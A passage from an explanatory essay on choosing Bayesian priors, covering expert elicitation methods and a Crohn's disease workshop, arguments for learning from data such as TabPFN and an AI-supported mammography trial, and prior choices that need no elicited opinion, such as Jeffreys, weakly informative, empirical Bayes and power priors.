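The doctor's response rate is a simple example of this problem. If the facilitator asks only how likely the next patient is to respond, an answer of 30% fits Beta(6, 14) and Beta(60, 140) equally well, although the first carries as much weight as data from 20 patients and the second as much as data from 200. Asking about the next 20 patients does not help much, because both priors predict 6 responses on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 for Beta(6, 14) and 2.1 for Beta(60, 140). The doctor would have to judge this small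 difference accurately for the answer to distinguish the two priors.

When an expert gives quartiles for a continuous outcome, their spread reflects both the variation between individuals and her uncertainty about the group's average. Suppose her quartiles imply a total standard deviation of 1. Because variances add, the same quartiles could come from standard deviations of 0.96 for the variation between individuals and 0.28 for her uncertainty about the average, or from 0.8 and 0.6. The prior for the average would carry as much information as data from about 12 patients in the first case, but fewer than 2 in the second.

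As one remedy, Kadane and Robert Winkler proposed asking about the average of the outcomes first and about the variation between individuals separately. In the *elicito* example, the question about the share of variation explained gives some of this extra information. Bockting and Bürkner also advise running the search several times and showing the expert the resulting priors. If she finds some implausible, the facilitator needs to ask more questions. If all seem plausible, the analyst can choose one or average them.

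### Learning from comparisons and past decisions

Some methods don't ask for probabilities. In an example Falconer and colleagues discuss, a company wants to know where its security system is most likely to fail. An expert compares locations in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. She rates industrial areas at 7 against the countryside and at 5 against both city centres and suburbs, and rates each of these at 3 against the countryside. The standard calculation turns her ratings into weights of about 63% for industrial areas, 15% each for city centres and suburbs, and 6% for the countryside. These weights are only relative. They would be the same whether the system failed once a week or once a century, so the facilitator still needs an estimate of the overall failure rate.

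An expert can also compare simulated datasets. In one method, a computer generates pairs of datasets from different parameter values, and the expert picks the more realistic one in each pair. A statistical model then uses her choices to estimate which parameter values she finds believable. She needs to know what real data look like but doesn't need to know much statistics. Her choices may depend on how the datasets are plotted. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of visualisation can affect the priors that even experienced Bayesian statisticians set.

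Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, use decisions that experts have already made instead of interviewing them. Their example is the New York State parole board. They assume that when the board refuses parole, it considers the prisoner likely to reoffend, so a model that predicts the board's decisions can represent its beliefs about reoffending. They fitted a logistic regression to four fifths of 9,580 first hearings and tested it on the rest. It predicted about 80% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 73% for predicting a refusal every time.

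The resulting priors are hard to accept as the board's beliefs. For one 29-year-old convicted of driving under the influence, the method produced a Beta(1181, 7) prior, which implies a 99% chance of reoffending and carries the weight of nearly 1,200 observations. The distribution is so narrow largely because thousands of hearings allow a precise estimate of the board's habits, and that precision doesn't show how sure the board was about this man. A board may also refuse parole because the crime was grave, or because releasing the wrong person would have serious consequences.

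The priors also changed when Falconer and colleagues altered only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity. They consider their method's ability to expose such influences an advantage, though they note that ethnicity may stand in for information missing from the records. They didn't compare the priors with actual reoffending.

### Beliefs that depend on each other

Learning about one parameter would often change an expert's beliefs about the others. For example, a doctor who learns that patients do better on placebo than she thought will probably expect them to do better on the drug as well. A facilitator who elicits a distribution for each parameter separately and multiplies them together assumes that there is no such dependence.

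The simplest solution is to ask about quantities that the expert regards as independent. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) recommends asking about the response to the control treatment and then about the difference that the drug makes. The experts and the facilitator agree beforehand whether to express this difference in absolute or relative terms, choosing whichever they think depends less on the control response.

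If no such choice works, someone has to judge the correlations. One way is to ask them how likely two quantities are to fall on the same side of their medians. The answer is 1/2 for independent quantities. For a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, it is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an answer of 2/3 implies a correlation of 0.5. Many researchers consider correlations difficult to judge, but Mikkola and colleagues cite a comparison of six methods in which asking for the correlation directly was a reasonable approach.

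The number of correlations grows quickly with the number of parameters, and a model with 10 parameters has 45. The expert can't choose them freely. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has one of 0.9 with C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who considers each pair separately could easily break this rule. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) builds up the correlations in steps, using a structure called a vine that always produces a possible set. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) shows that a neural network can learn correlated priors when given the exact correlations, but leaves how to get these from experts to future work.

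### A day with Crohn's disease specialists

Noor and colleagues held their Crohn's disease workshop in London on 11 November 2024, after a rehearsal with five clinicians who helped clarify the questions. The 11 specialists watched a training video and filled in a questionnaire before they arrived. Each specialist gave 16 answers, two to determine their prior for remission on placebo and two to determine their prior for the effect of each of the seven treatments.

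The team adapted its questions from those for the MYPAN trial, which *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* sets out in full. That trial compared a new drug with the standard one, and its four main questions were:

1. What do you think the remission rate on the standard drug is?
2. What rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds?
3. What is the chance that the new drug has a higher remission rate than the standard one?
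4. What is the chance that the standard drug's rate is higher by more than 10 percentage points?

One MYPAN expert answered 0.65, 0.45, 0.63 and 0.05. The method treats 0.65 as the peak of a Beta distribution and 0.45 as its lower quartile, which gives roughly Beta(3, 2). This prior carries only about as much information as data from five patients. The new drug's effect has a normal prior on the log-odds scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the effect is positive is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting this probability to 0.63 makes μ about a third of σ, and a computer searches for the σ that matches the answer of 0.05. The experts also answered two extra questions about the new drug, which helped the statisticians spot inconsistencies.

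The MYPAN questions were for a trial meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than the standard one, so the Crohn's team changed the method to suit trials meant to show that a drug is better than placebo. In the one-to-one meetings with statisticians, a web application redrew the curves whenever an answer changed. Each specialist discussed placebo and intravenous infliximab first, then the other six treatments in random order so that the order would not favour any of them. Specialists couldn't discuss their priors with each other until these meetings were over. They then saw everyone's curves and could revise their own. Once the organisers had locked the individual answers, the group agreed on a consensus.

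| Treatment | Mean remission rate (90% interval) | Prior for the log-odds ratio against placebo | Implied chance of beating placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.46) | | |
| Infliximab, intravenous | 0.58 (0.09 to 0.96) | N(1.90, 2.20²) | 81% |
| Infliximab, under the skin | 0.53 (0.09 to 0.93) | N(1.60, 1.55²) | 85% |
| Upadacitinib | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.90) | N(1.10, 1.70²) | 74% |
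| Adalimumab | 0.39 (0.06 to 0.82) | N(0.83, 0.97²) | 80% |
| Anti-IL-23 drugs | 0.36 (0.04 to 0.82) | N(0.62, 1.41²) | 67% |
| Ustekinumab | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.77) | N(0.53, 1.04²) | 69% |
| Vedolizumab, intravenous | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.60) | N(0, 0.64²) | 50% |

The last column is Φ(μ/σ), calculated from the published priors. Upadacitinib has a higher mean remission rate than adalimumab but a lower chance of beating placebo. The specialists were less sure about upadacitinib's effect, so its prior allows for very large benefits as well as a one-in-four chance that it does worse than placebo. Noor and colleagues suggest giving priority to upadacitinib and infliximab injected under the skin in future trials. This is reasonable for upadacitinib partly because the specialists knew so little about its effect.

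The specialists estimated how well each drug would work if patients otherwise received the best standard care, so the priors may be too optimistic for an ordinary trial. Trials can eventually test some of these priors. A placebo-controlled trial of guselkumab, one of the anti-IL-23 drugs, had finished recruiting when the paper came out, but its results had not yet been reported.

### Why few people use these tools

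Mikkola and colleagues give three reasons why elicitation is rare in everyday modelling, and consider them about equally important. The technical reason is that nobody knows how to elicit priors accurately and efficiently for an arbitrary model. Among the methods in which experts are asked about observable outcomes, they found 27 tied to a particular kind of model and only one that wasn't. The practical reason is a lack of convenient software. Someone building a model in Stan, a popular program for Bayesian analysis, could not open an elicitation tool for it.

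The third reason Mikkola and colleagues give, which they call societal, is a shortage of convincing success stories. A prominent success would attract money for better tools, but it is hard to achieve without them. They think one good tool for one widely used program could break this cycle. They suggest that using elicited priors in the Stan models of COVID-19 measures would probably have been enough to raise awareness. They say this diagnosis is their own assessment and that they know of no systematic research on the question.

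Newer software has made the most progress on the technical problem. *elicito* works with many kinds of models, priors and questions, and Bockting and Bürkner describe two other general packages from 2023, PreliZ and pbbo. The practical problem remains. Users of *elicito* have to write their model in code compatible with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and Bockting and Bürkner call the package "relatively technical". *bayprior* has a point-and-click interface, but its elicitation tools fit a standard distribution to one quantity at a time.

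*PriorWeaver* (2025) describes software for beginners. Users draw what they believe about the variables and how they are related, and the software builds a dataset from these drawings and derives priors from it. In a study, 17 people new to Bayesian analysis had more control and confidence with it than with a tool based on existing techniques, and their priors were closer to what they expected.

That is evidence that beginners can express their beliefs with the tool, but the beliefs may still be wrong. Mikkola and colleagues warn that an expert's opinion of her own prior can suffer from the same biases as the prior. They suggest a stricter test, in which researchers train people on data from a known distribution and then check whether the elicitation method recovers that distribution.

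## The case for learning from data instead

In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to build programs from expert knowledge on a large scale. These programs, called expert systems, reasoned from rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". A knowledge engineer, whose job was much like a facilitator's, interviewed a specialist and wrote down the rules one by one. The case for learning from data starts with the difficulties these researchers ran into.

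### Why expert systems got stuck

In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) estimated that interviews with specialists typically produced a few rules a day, while a complex task might need hundreds or even thousands. At three rules a day, a 1,000-rule system would take a specialist more than a year of working days. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, had already called this the "bottleneck" problem. The alternative was to let a program work out the rules from past cases. The specialist then only has to classify each case, which she can often do without being able to explain how she knows.

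Expert systems were also brittle. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, observed that large programs tend to fail on problems their builders had not foreseen. They proposed writing down far more knowledge, including common sense, because they thought machine learning would have difficulty "scaling up" without it. After 35 years of this work, the company Cyc (2021) was promoting what it described as tens of millions of rules. It also complained that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs a large volume of training data, and can't explain its results.

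Experts have to supply much less information for an elicited prior than they did for a rule base. Each specialist in the Crohn's workshop gave only 16 answers. The bottleneck in getting knowledge from experts is a stronger objection to networks that experts build in full, because the number of questions can grow very quickly. A model can also be brittle whenever an expert wrongly rules something out.

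### Simple models with a lot of data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) recommended giving up on elegant theories of language and relying on data. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences, and nobody had annotated it by hand. The older Brown Corpus had careful annotations but only a million words. Halevy and colleagues argued that the size of the Google collection outweighed its faults because it captured even very rare uses of language.

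Halevy and colleagues drew their main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation. The best translation programs of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and their developers added general rules only where these worked better than memorising, as they did for dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues reported that simple models with a lot of data invariably did better than elaborate ones with less. They also suggested that many tasks have a threshold amount of data above which a method works well. In one project, a program that filled gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs gave poor results with thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm gave quite good results with millions.

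Cost was another argument for learning from data. One project turned a chemistry textbook into formal statements that a computer could reason with, but this cost $10,000 per page, which nobody could afford for the web.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on how machines learn by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He singles out search and learning because both keep improving as computers get faster.

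His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. He says this always helps in the short term, but later progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from someone who used more computation instead. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice, because they compete for researchers' time and because built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated and less able to benefit from faster computers.

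Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features, but modern networks learn their own features instead.

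Even these networks contain some human assumptions. Sutton notes that they keep convolution, which assumes that an object is the same wherever it appears. He advises building in only general methods for finding patterns and leaving out what people have already discovered.

### Fields with little data

However, all of these examples come from fields where data are abundant or easy to simulate. The rules of chess and Go are completely known, so a computer can play itself as many times as computing power allows. Nobody understands Crohn's disease well enough to simulate new patients, and faster computers don't provide more patients with a rare disease to study. Sutton also agrees that human knowledge helps in the short term, which is the situation of a doctor who has to choose a treatment this year.

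Halevy and colleagues attribute the success of machine translation and speech recognition to the large supply of examples people create by translating and transcribing every day. Tasks that needed specially annotated data had no such supply. Annotation was slow and expensive, and experts found it hard to agree.

One argument for learning from data is that fields don't stay short of it. Hospitals, for example, accumulate records through their routine work. Another argument is that a network can learn most of what it needs from other datasets or simulated data before training on a small dataset.

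### A trial of breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening has become rich in data. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

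| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false alarms beyond what chance could explain, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

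The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer reports a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and they succeeded.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

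Other trials found benefits from AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. In another study, one radiologist and AI together found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

These trials tested whether a learned model helps experts, and didn't compare it with a model built from what radiologists say they know. That kind of model would be hard to build, because a radiologist would have to describe in numbers what makes a shadow suspicious. But learning from data doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable. Sánchez also cites a sepsis warning system already used in hospitals, which had an AUC of 0.63 in an independent test, only modestly better than chance.

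### Starting from other data

Most researchers have far fewer than 200,000 examples, and the usual remedy is pretraining. A developer first trains a network on a large general dataset, often by hiding part of each example and having the network predict it, which requires no labels. The developer then fine-tunes the network by continuing the training on a small labelled dataset for the intended task. Using what a network learned on one task for another is called transfer.

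*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) explains that networks pretrained in this way, known as foundation models, can often match or beat models built for a single task with fewer labelled examples. A network pretrained on photographs already responds to edges and textures, so it doesn't have to relearn them from a few hundred scans. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained weights act somewhat like the centre of a prior, and the amount that fine-tuning may change them acts like its scale. As with any prior, pretraining helps only if the starting point suits the new problem.

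Transfer is harder for tables of numbers, where a column may contain blood pressures in one dataset and melting points in the next. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, also note that most tables are small. On OpenML, a popular website for sharing datasets, 76% have fewer than 10,000 rows. Their solution, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on invented tables.

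### How TabPFN works

TabPFN's training teaches it how to learn from a table, and it doesn't have to train again for each new one. The process has four steps:

1. A program invents a dataset. It draws a random causal diagram, like those experts draw for Bayesian networks, and attaches a random function to each arrow. It then feeds random numbers in at the top and records the values that come out at each node. Some nodes become the table's columns and another becomes the outcome to predict.
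2. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network sees the rest of the table and predicts the hidden values, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
3. This is repeated for about 100 million invented datasets. The weights then stay fixed.
4. A user supplies a real table in which some rows have known outcomes and others don't. The network reads the whole table and predicts the missing outcomes in one pass.

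This procedure approximates Bayesian inference. For example, suppose a programmer draws a response rate from the doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior and simulates 21 patients who respond at that rate. A network receives the first 20 outcomes and estimates the probability that the last patient responds. The programmer repeats this millions of times with new response rates. When 12 of the first 20 patients respond, the last one responds 45% of the time on average, so the network minimizes its error by answering 0.45. Bayes' rule gave the same answer earlier, but the programmer never gave the network the rule or the numbers 6 and 14. If the programmer had used the more confident doctor's Beta(60, 140) prior, the network would have learned to answer 0.33.

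The same reasoning applies to whole tables. TabPFN approximates

p(y_new | x_new, D) = ∫ p(y_new | x_new, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x_new is a new row and y_new is its outcome. Each φ is a process that could have generated the table, described by a causal diagram and its functions. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that were more common in the invented data and that explain D better. The program that invents the datasets determines how common each process is, so that program is the prior.

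### How well it predicts

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The task was to predict a category in 29 of them and a number in the other 28. The strongest competitor was usually CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers rescaled the scores on every dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. For categories, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752, both with default settings. For numbers, the averages were 0.923 and 0.872. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories, and still did better than competitors that had four hours for tuning.

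Rescaling can make small differences look large, since the worst method gets 0 even if it is nearly as good as the best. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's accuracy with half as many training rows, which is more informative. Elicitation is meant to reduce the need for data in the same way, but TabPFN did so without anyone having to question an expert on the subject.

The first version of TabPFN, in 2023, could handle 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by Prior Labs, which develops the model, presents a version for up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. The table shows its results on five of the report's seven benchmarks, all of which it led. The last column shows how often it beat the best method that wasn't a pretrained table model.

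| Benchmark | Datasets | Rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 standard tables | 1st of 89 | 96% |
| TALENT | 300 standard tables | 1st of 37 | 91% |
| STRABLE | 108 tables containing text | 1st of 197 | 98% |
| MulTaBench | 40 tables with text or images | 1st of 14 | 95% |
| BeyondArena | Varied, from 100 to a million rows | 1st of 29 | 79% |

On all of these except TALENT, the ranks are for a variant that does extra computation for each prediction. Prior Labs does not disclose how this variant works.

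BeyondArena is the hardest of these tests for pretrained models because it includes predictions for groups missing from the training data, such as new hospitals or countries, and for later dates. *Beyond IID (2026)*, which introduced the test and has contributors from Prior Labs, found that earlier pretrained models did worse than conventional ones on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional networks still outperform TabPFN-3.5 on grouped data, later dates and very large tables, though by a smaller margin. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks for grouped data and later dates.

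Results on medical data are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow (2026)* compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between runs.

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 ± 0.028 | 0.828 ± 0.022 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 ± 0.029 | 0.885 ± 0.041 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.792 ± 0.010 | 0.819 ± 0.005 |
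| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.759 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.002 |

TabPFN-3's lead on the two small datasets is within this variation, but XGBoost's lead on the larger intensive-care datasets exceeds it. The title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* states a similar conclusion. Pretraining can improve predictions from a small dataset, but its advantage in medicine is less clear than the general benchmarks suggest.

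Most of these tables would also count as large in work on elicitation. *Beyond IID* excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, but *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) uses just 20 observations to compare TabPFN with priors supplied by language models.

### Human choices in the invented data

TabPFN doesn't need an expert's prior, but people still designed the program that generates its training data. Hollmann and colleagues decided how large the causal diagrams could be, which functions could connect the nodes and how much noise to add. They chose the ranges to cover what they expected in real tables. If real data fall well outside those ranges, there is no good reason to expect the network to be accurate.

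The designers also revise these choices. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the invented data to include more realistic tables with many columns and more cases where the network has to predict for a new group. Earlier pretrained models had been weak in both areas, so human knowledge of where the old prior failed helped improve the new one.

This knowledge is about tables in general. The specialists in the Crohn's workshop had beliefs about particular drugs, and nothing in TabPFN's invented data represents those beliefs. Hollmann and colleagues say that performing well on real problems often requires expertise in the subject, for instance to combine or remove columns. Sutton could reply that inventing varied datasets is the kind of general method he recommends, and that it improves with more computation. Both points are fair, because TabPFN relies on its designers' assumptions about many problems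 instead of an expert's knowledge of one.

### What learning from data leaves open

Cyc's complaint that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes still has merit. TabPFN learns from causal diagrams, but only to predict a hidden column. It could learn that lung cancer patients who had surgery lived longer without learning that surgeons chose the fitter patients. Prior Labs mentions related networks that estimate the effects of treatments, but when several causal diagrams fit the same records equally well, those estimates depend on the assumptions behind the invented data. An experiment can settle the matter. The Swedish trial assigned women at random, so the extra detections can be attributed to AI support, but many questions don't allow such an experiment.

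A network also needs outcomes to learn from, and a new reactor design or an untried drug has none. Without known outcomes, TabPFN's predictions could only reflect the invented datasets it was trained on, which contain nothing about reactors or drugs. An engineer or a doctor may know how similar designs or related drugs have performed.

*Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) discusses the remaining difficulty, which is whether people are justified in believing the outputs of systems whose workings they don't fully understand. Beisbart thinks it fair to believe the next prediction from AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its track record is so good. This kind of justification requires that someone has checked many similar predictions, but not that anyone can follow the network's reasoning.

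Hollmann and colleagues offer another way to explain a prediction, by calculating how much each column contributed to it. This can show that the network relied heavily on a patient's age, but not whether it was right to. An elicited prior is easier to challenge because a critic can question the expert's reasons. This matters most for decisions with no track record, such as whether to approve the first drug for a rare disease after a trial with 40 patients.

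## The case for Bayesian methods without elicited opinion

Many statisticians who use Bayes' rule never ask an expert for a probability. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calls it a common misconception to equate Bayesian methods with informative priors, which bring outside knowledge into an analysis. In two of the cases it describes, the benefit came from Bayesian rules for stopping a trial early or changing which patients it recruits. In *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (2026), Turner, Tweed and Duong reviewed trials designed to settle whether a treatment works. Investigators most often said they chose a Bayesian analysis because it let them make direct probability statements, and they seldom used informative priors. Practice is similar in software engineering research, where a focus group participant in *All About That Bayes* (2026) says that most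 priors are very uninformative to avoid biasing the results.

These analysts still need a prior. They can take it from a formula, choose a broad distribution that excludes only absurd values, estimate it from the current data, or base it on earlier studies.

### Priors from a formula

A flat prior, the obvious way to express ignorance, makes every value equally likely on one scale but not on another. If the doctor considers every response rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, she gives a 50% chance to θ being below 0.5. The chance that two patients both respond is θ², which is below 0.25 exactly when θ is below 0.5, so she must also give a 50% chance to θ² being below 0.25. A colleague who started with a flat prior on θ² would give a 25% chance to θ² being below 0.25.

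The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer on every scale:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation can locate the parameter when its true value is θ. For a yes/no outcome it is 1/(θ(1−θ)), so the rule gives a Beta(½, ½) prior, which has the weight of only one patient. After 12 of 20 patients respond, the posterior is Beta(12.5, 8.5), with a mean of 0.60, compared with 0.45 under the doctor's own prior.

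José Bernardo's reference priors, which James Berger helped to develop, extend this idea. They maximise the amount that the data are expected to change the prior:

∫ p(y) ∫ p(θ | y) log[p(θ | y) / p(θ)] dθ dy

The inner integral measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and the outer integral averages this over the possible datasets. Statisticians find the prior that maximizes this average as the number of observations grows without limit. For a standard model with one unknown parameter, this is the Jeffreys prior.

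Berger defended this approach in 2006, in the same journal issue as Goldstein's case for subjective analysis. He argued, largely on practical grounds, that experts can describe only a few features of their beliefs about a model with many unknowns, so analysts have to fill in the rest by convention anyway. He added that people who use the results, such as regulators, often want conclusions that don't depend on who did the analysis. But he warned against casually choosing a flat or extremely wide prior and calling the result objective.

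*Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often produce excellent answers but objects to calling them "objective". When a model has several unknowns, a reference prior can depend on which one interests the analyst most and how she ranks the others. Different formal priors can also lead to noticeably different scientific conclusions from the same data.

### Broad priors that exclude the absurd

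The blog post *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) shows how a flat prior can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a study estimates an effect at exactly one standard error above zero. An estimate at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 32% of the time if there were no effect. Yet a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive, or odds of about 5 to 1.

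Under a flat prior on an unlimited scale, an effect of 100 standard errors is as plausible as an effect of one. Replacing the flat prior with a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ standard errors, multiplies the estimate by τ²/(τ²+1) and makes the conclusion more cautious.

| Prior for the effect | Best estimate | Chance that the effect is positive | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
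| Flat | 1.0 | 84% | 5 to 1 |
| Normal, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 3 to 1 |
| Normal, τ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 67% | 2 to 1 |

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, favours weakly informative priors, which are broad but rule out absurd values. Yao and Gelman (2020) write in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* that flat or weak priors lead to "terrible inferences about things we care about" and that subjective priors are incoherent. They concede that avoiding flat, weak or conventional priors would go against most Bayesian practice.

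A prior that looks broad can have absurd implications. Suppose an analyst, hoping to assume very little, puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on the log-odds that a patient responds. This prior puts 65% of the probability on response rates below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1.5 is much more reasonable, because it puts 95% of the probability on response rates between about 5% and 95%. The analyst can discover the problem by simulating patients from the prior before looking at any data.

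Gelman, Daniel Simpson and Michael Betancourt argued in 2017 that a prior can often be understood only in the context of the likelihood. For example, suppose the age coefficient in the earlier model of complications has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a value of 1 is unremarkable. If the model measures age in years, a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of a complication by about 485 million between ages 50 and 70, so the prior is absurd. If it measures age in decades, the odds rise about sevenfold, and the same prior is sensible.

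Advocates of elicitation can point out that weakly informative priors also use subject knowledge. A complication rate below 1% would be surprising for major surgery but normal for a vaccine, so whoever sets the prior has to know which values are implausible. Still, people who disagree about a treatment can often agree on a range of plausible values, which is much easier than agreeing on a best guess.

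### Letting the data set the prior

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior's centre or scale from the data themselves. It works when a dataset contains several similar groups. Suppose five hospitals each give a drug to 20 patients, and 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 of them respond. The average response rate is 0.50, which becomes the centre of the prior. To find the scale, the analyst compares how much the five rates vary with how much they would vary by chance:

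between-hospital variance = 0.025 − 0.0125 = 0.0125

The first number is the variance of the five observed rates, and the second is the variance expected from chance alone with 20 patients. A hospital's own rate gets a weight of 0.0125/(0.0125 + 0.0125), or one half, and the overall average gets the other half. The estimate for the best hospital falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the estimate for the worst rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The prior is about as informative as data from 19 patients, and no expert had to state it.

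With only five hospitals, the estimate of how much they really differ is rough. Simple empirical Bayes treats that estimate as exact, which makes the intervals too narrow. A hierarchical model avoids this by putting a prior on the between-hospital variance, but the choice of prior matters when there are few groups. The FDA describes how analysts applied such a model to a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide to estimate its effect in Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

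Pulling groups towards a common average also assumes that the analyst has no reason to expect a particular group to do better. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug aimed at a specific molecule. Patients whose tumours have that molecule should respond better than other patients, so treating the two groups as interchangeable would be wrong. Recognising this takes medical knowledge, even though the calculation uses no opinions about the size of the effect.

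### Discounting earlier studies

A prior can also come from a previous trial. The simplest method, the power prior, gives each earlier patient a fraction α of the weight of a new one:

posterior ∝ p(new data | θ) × p(old data | θ)^α × p₀(θ)

Here p₀ is a broad starting prior. Suppose 30 of 100 patients responded in an earlier trial, and the analyst counts each as a fifth of a patient because the trial was in another country. The earlier results then contribute 6 responses and 14 non-responses, the same as the doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior, so the rest of the calculation is nearly identical. But a critic can look up the earlier trial's results, which isn't possible for the doctor's 20 patients because they only measure her confidence.

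A critic could also dispute the choice of one fifth. Two trials in the National Academies' *Bayesian Approaches to Evaluating Clinical Trial Data* show how much this choice can matter. Both compared immunoglobulin with plasma exchange for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In the first trial, with 147 patients, the median time to walking was 55 days with immunoglobulin and 69 with plasma exchange, a ratio of 0.80 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.02). In the second, with 241 patients, the medians were 51 and 49 days, a ratio of 1.04 (0.80 to 1.4).

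The table combines them for different values of α, using a normal approximation on the log scale and a flat starting prior. A ratio below 1 favours immunoglobulin.

| Weight per earlier patient (α) | Earlier patients counted | Estimated ratio (95% interval) | Chance that immunoglobulin is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 (0.79 to 1.38) | 39% |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.99 (0.77 to 1.27) | 54% |
| 0.5 | 74 | 0.94 (0.76 to 1.17) | 71% |
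| 1 | 147 | 0.90 (0.75 to 1.08) | 87% |

A hierarchical model makes the reason for discounting more explicit. If the true log-ratios in different trials vary around a common average with standard deviation τ, one earlier trial with standard error s gives a prior with variance s² + 2τ². For the first trial, s is about 0.127. If τ is 0.1, meaning the true ratios typically differ from the average by about 10%, the earlier patients get about 45% of full weight. Analysts can estimate τ from how much the results differ when there are many earlier trials, but they have to judge it when there is only one.

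Other methods, such as robust mixture priors, adjust the discount automatically, borrowing less from the earlier trial when the new results disagree with it. This protects against prior-data conflict, but the FDA notes that someone must decide how to measure disagreement and how quickly the borrowing should decline.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 covers trials that support drug approval. It contains recommendations and is not legally binding. Companies had until 13 March to comment before the agency began work on a final version, and *bayprior* still cited the guidance as a draft in September.

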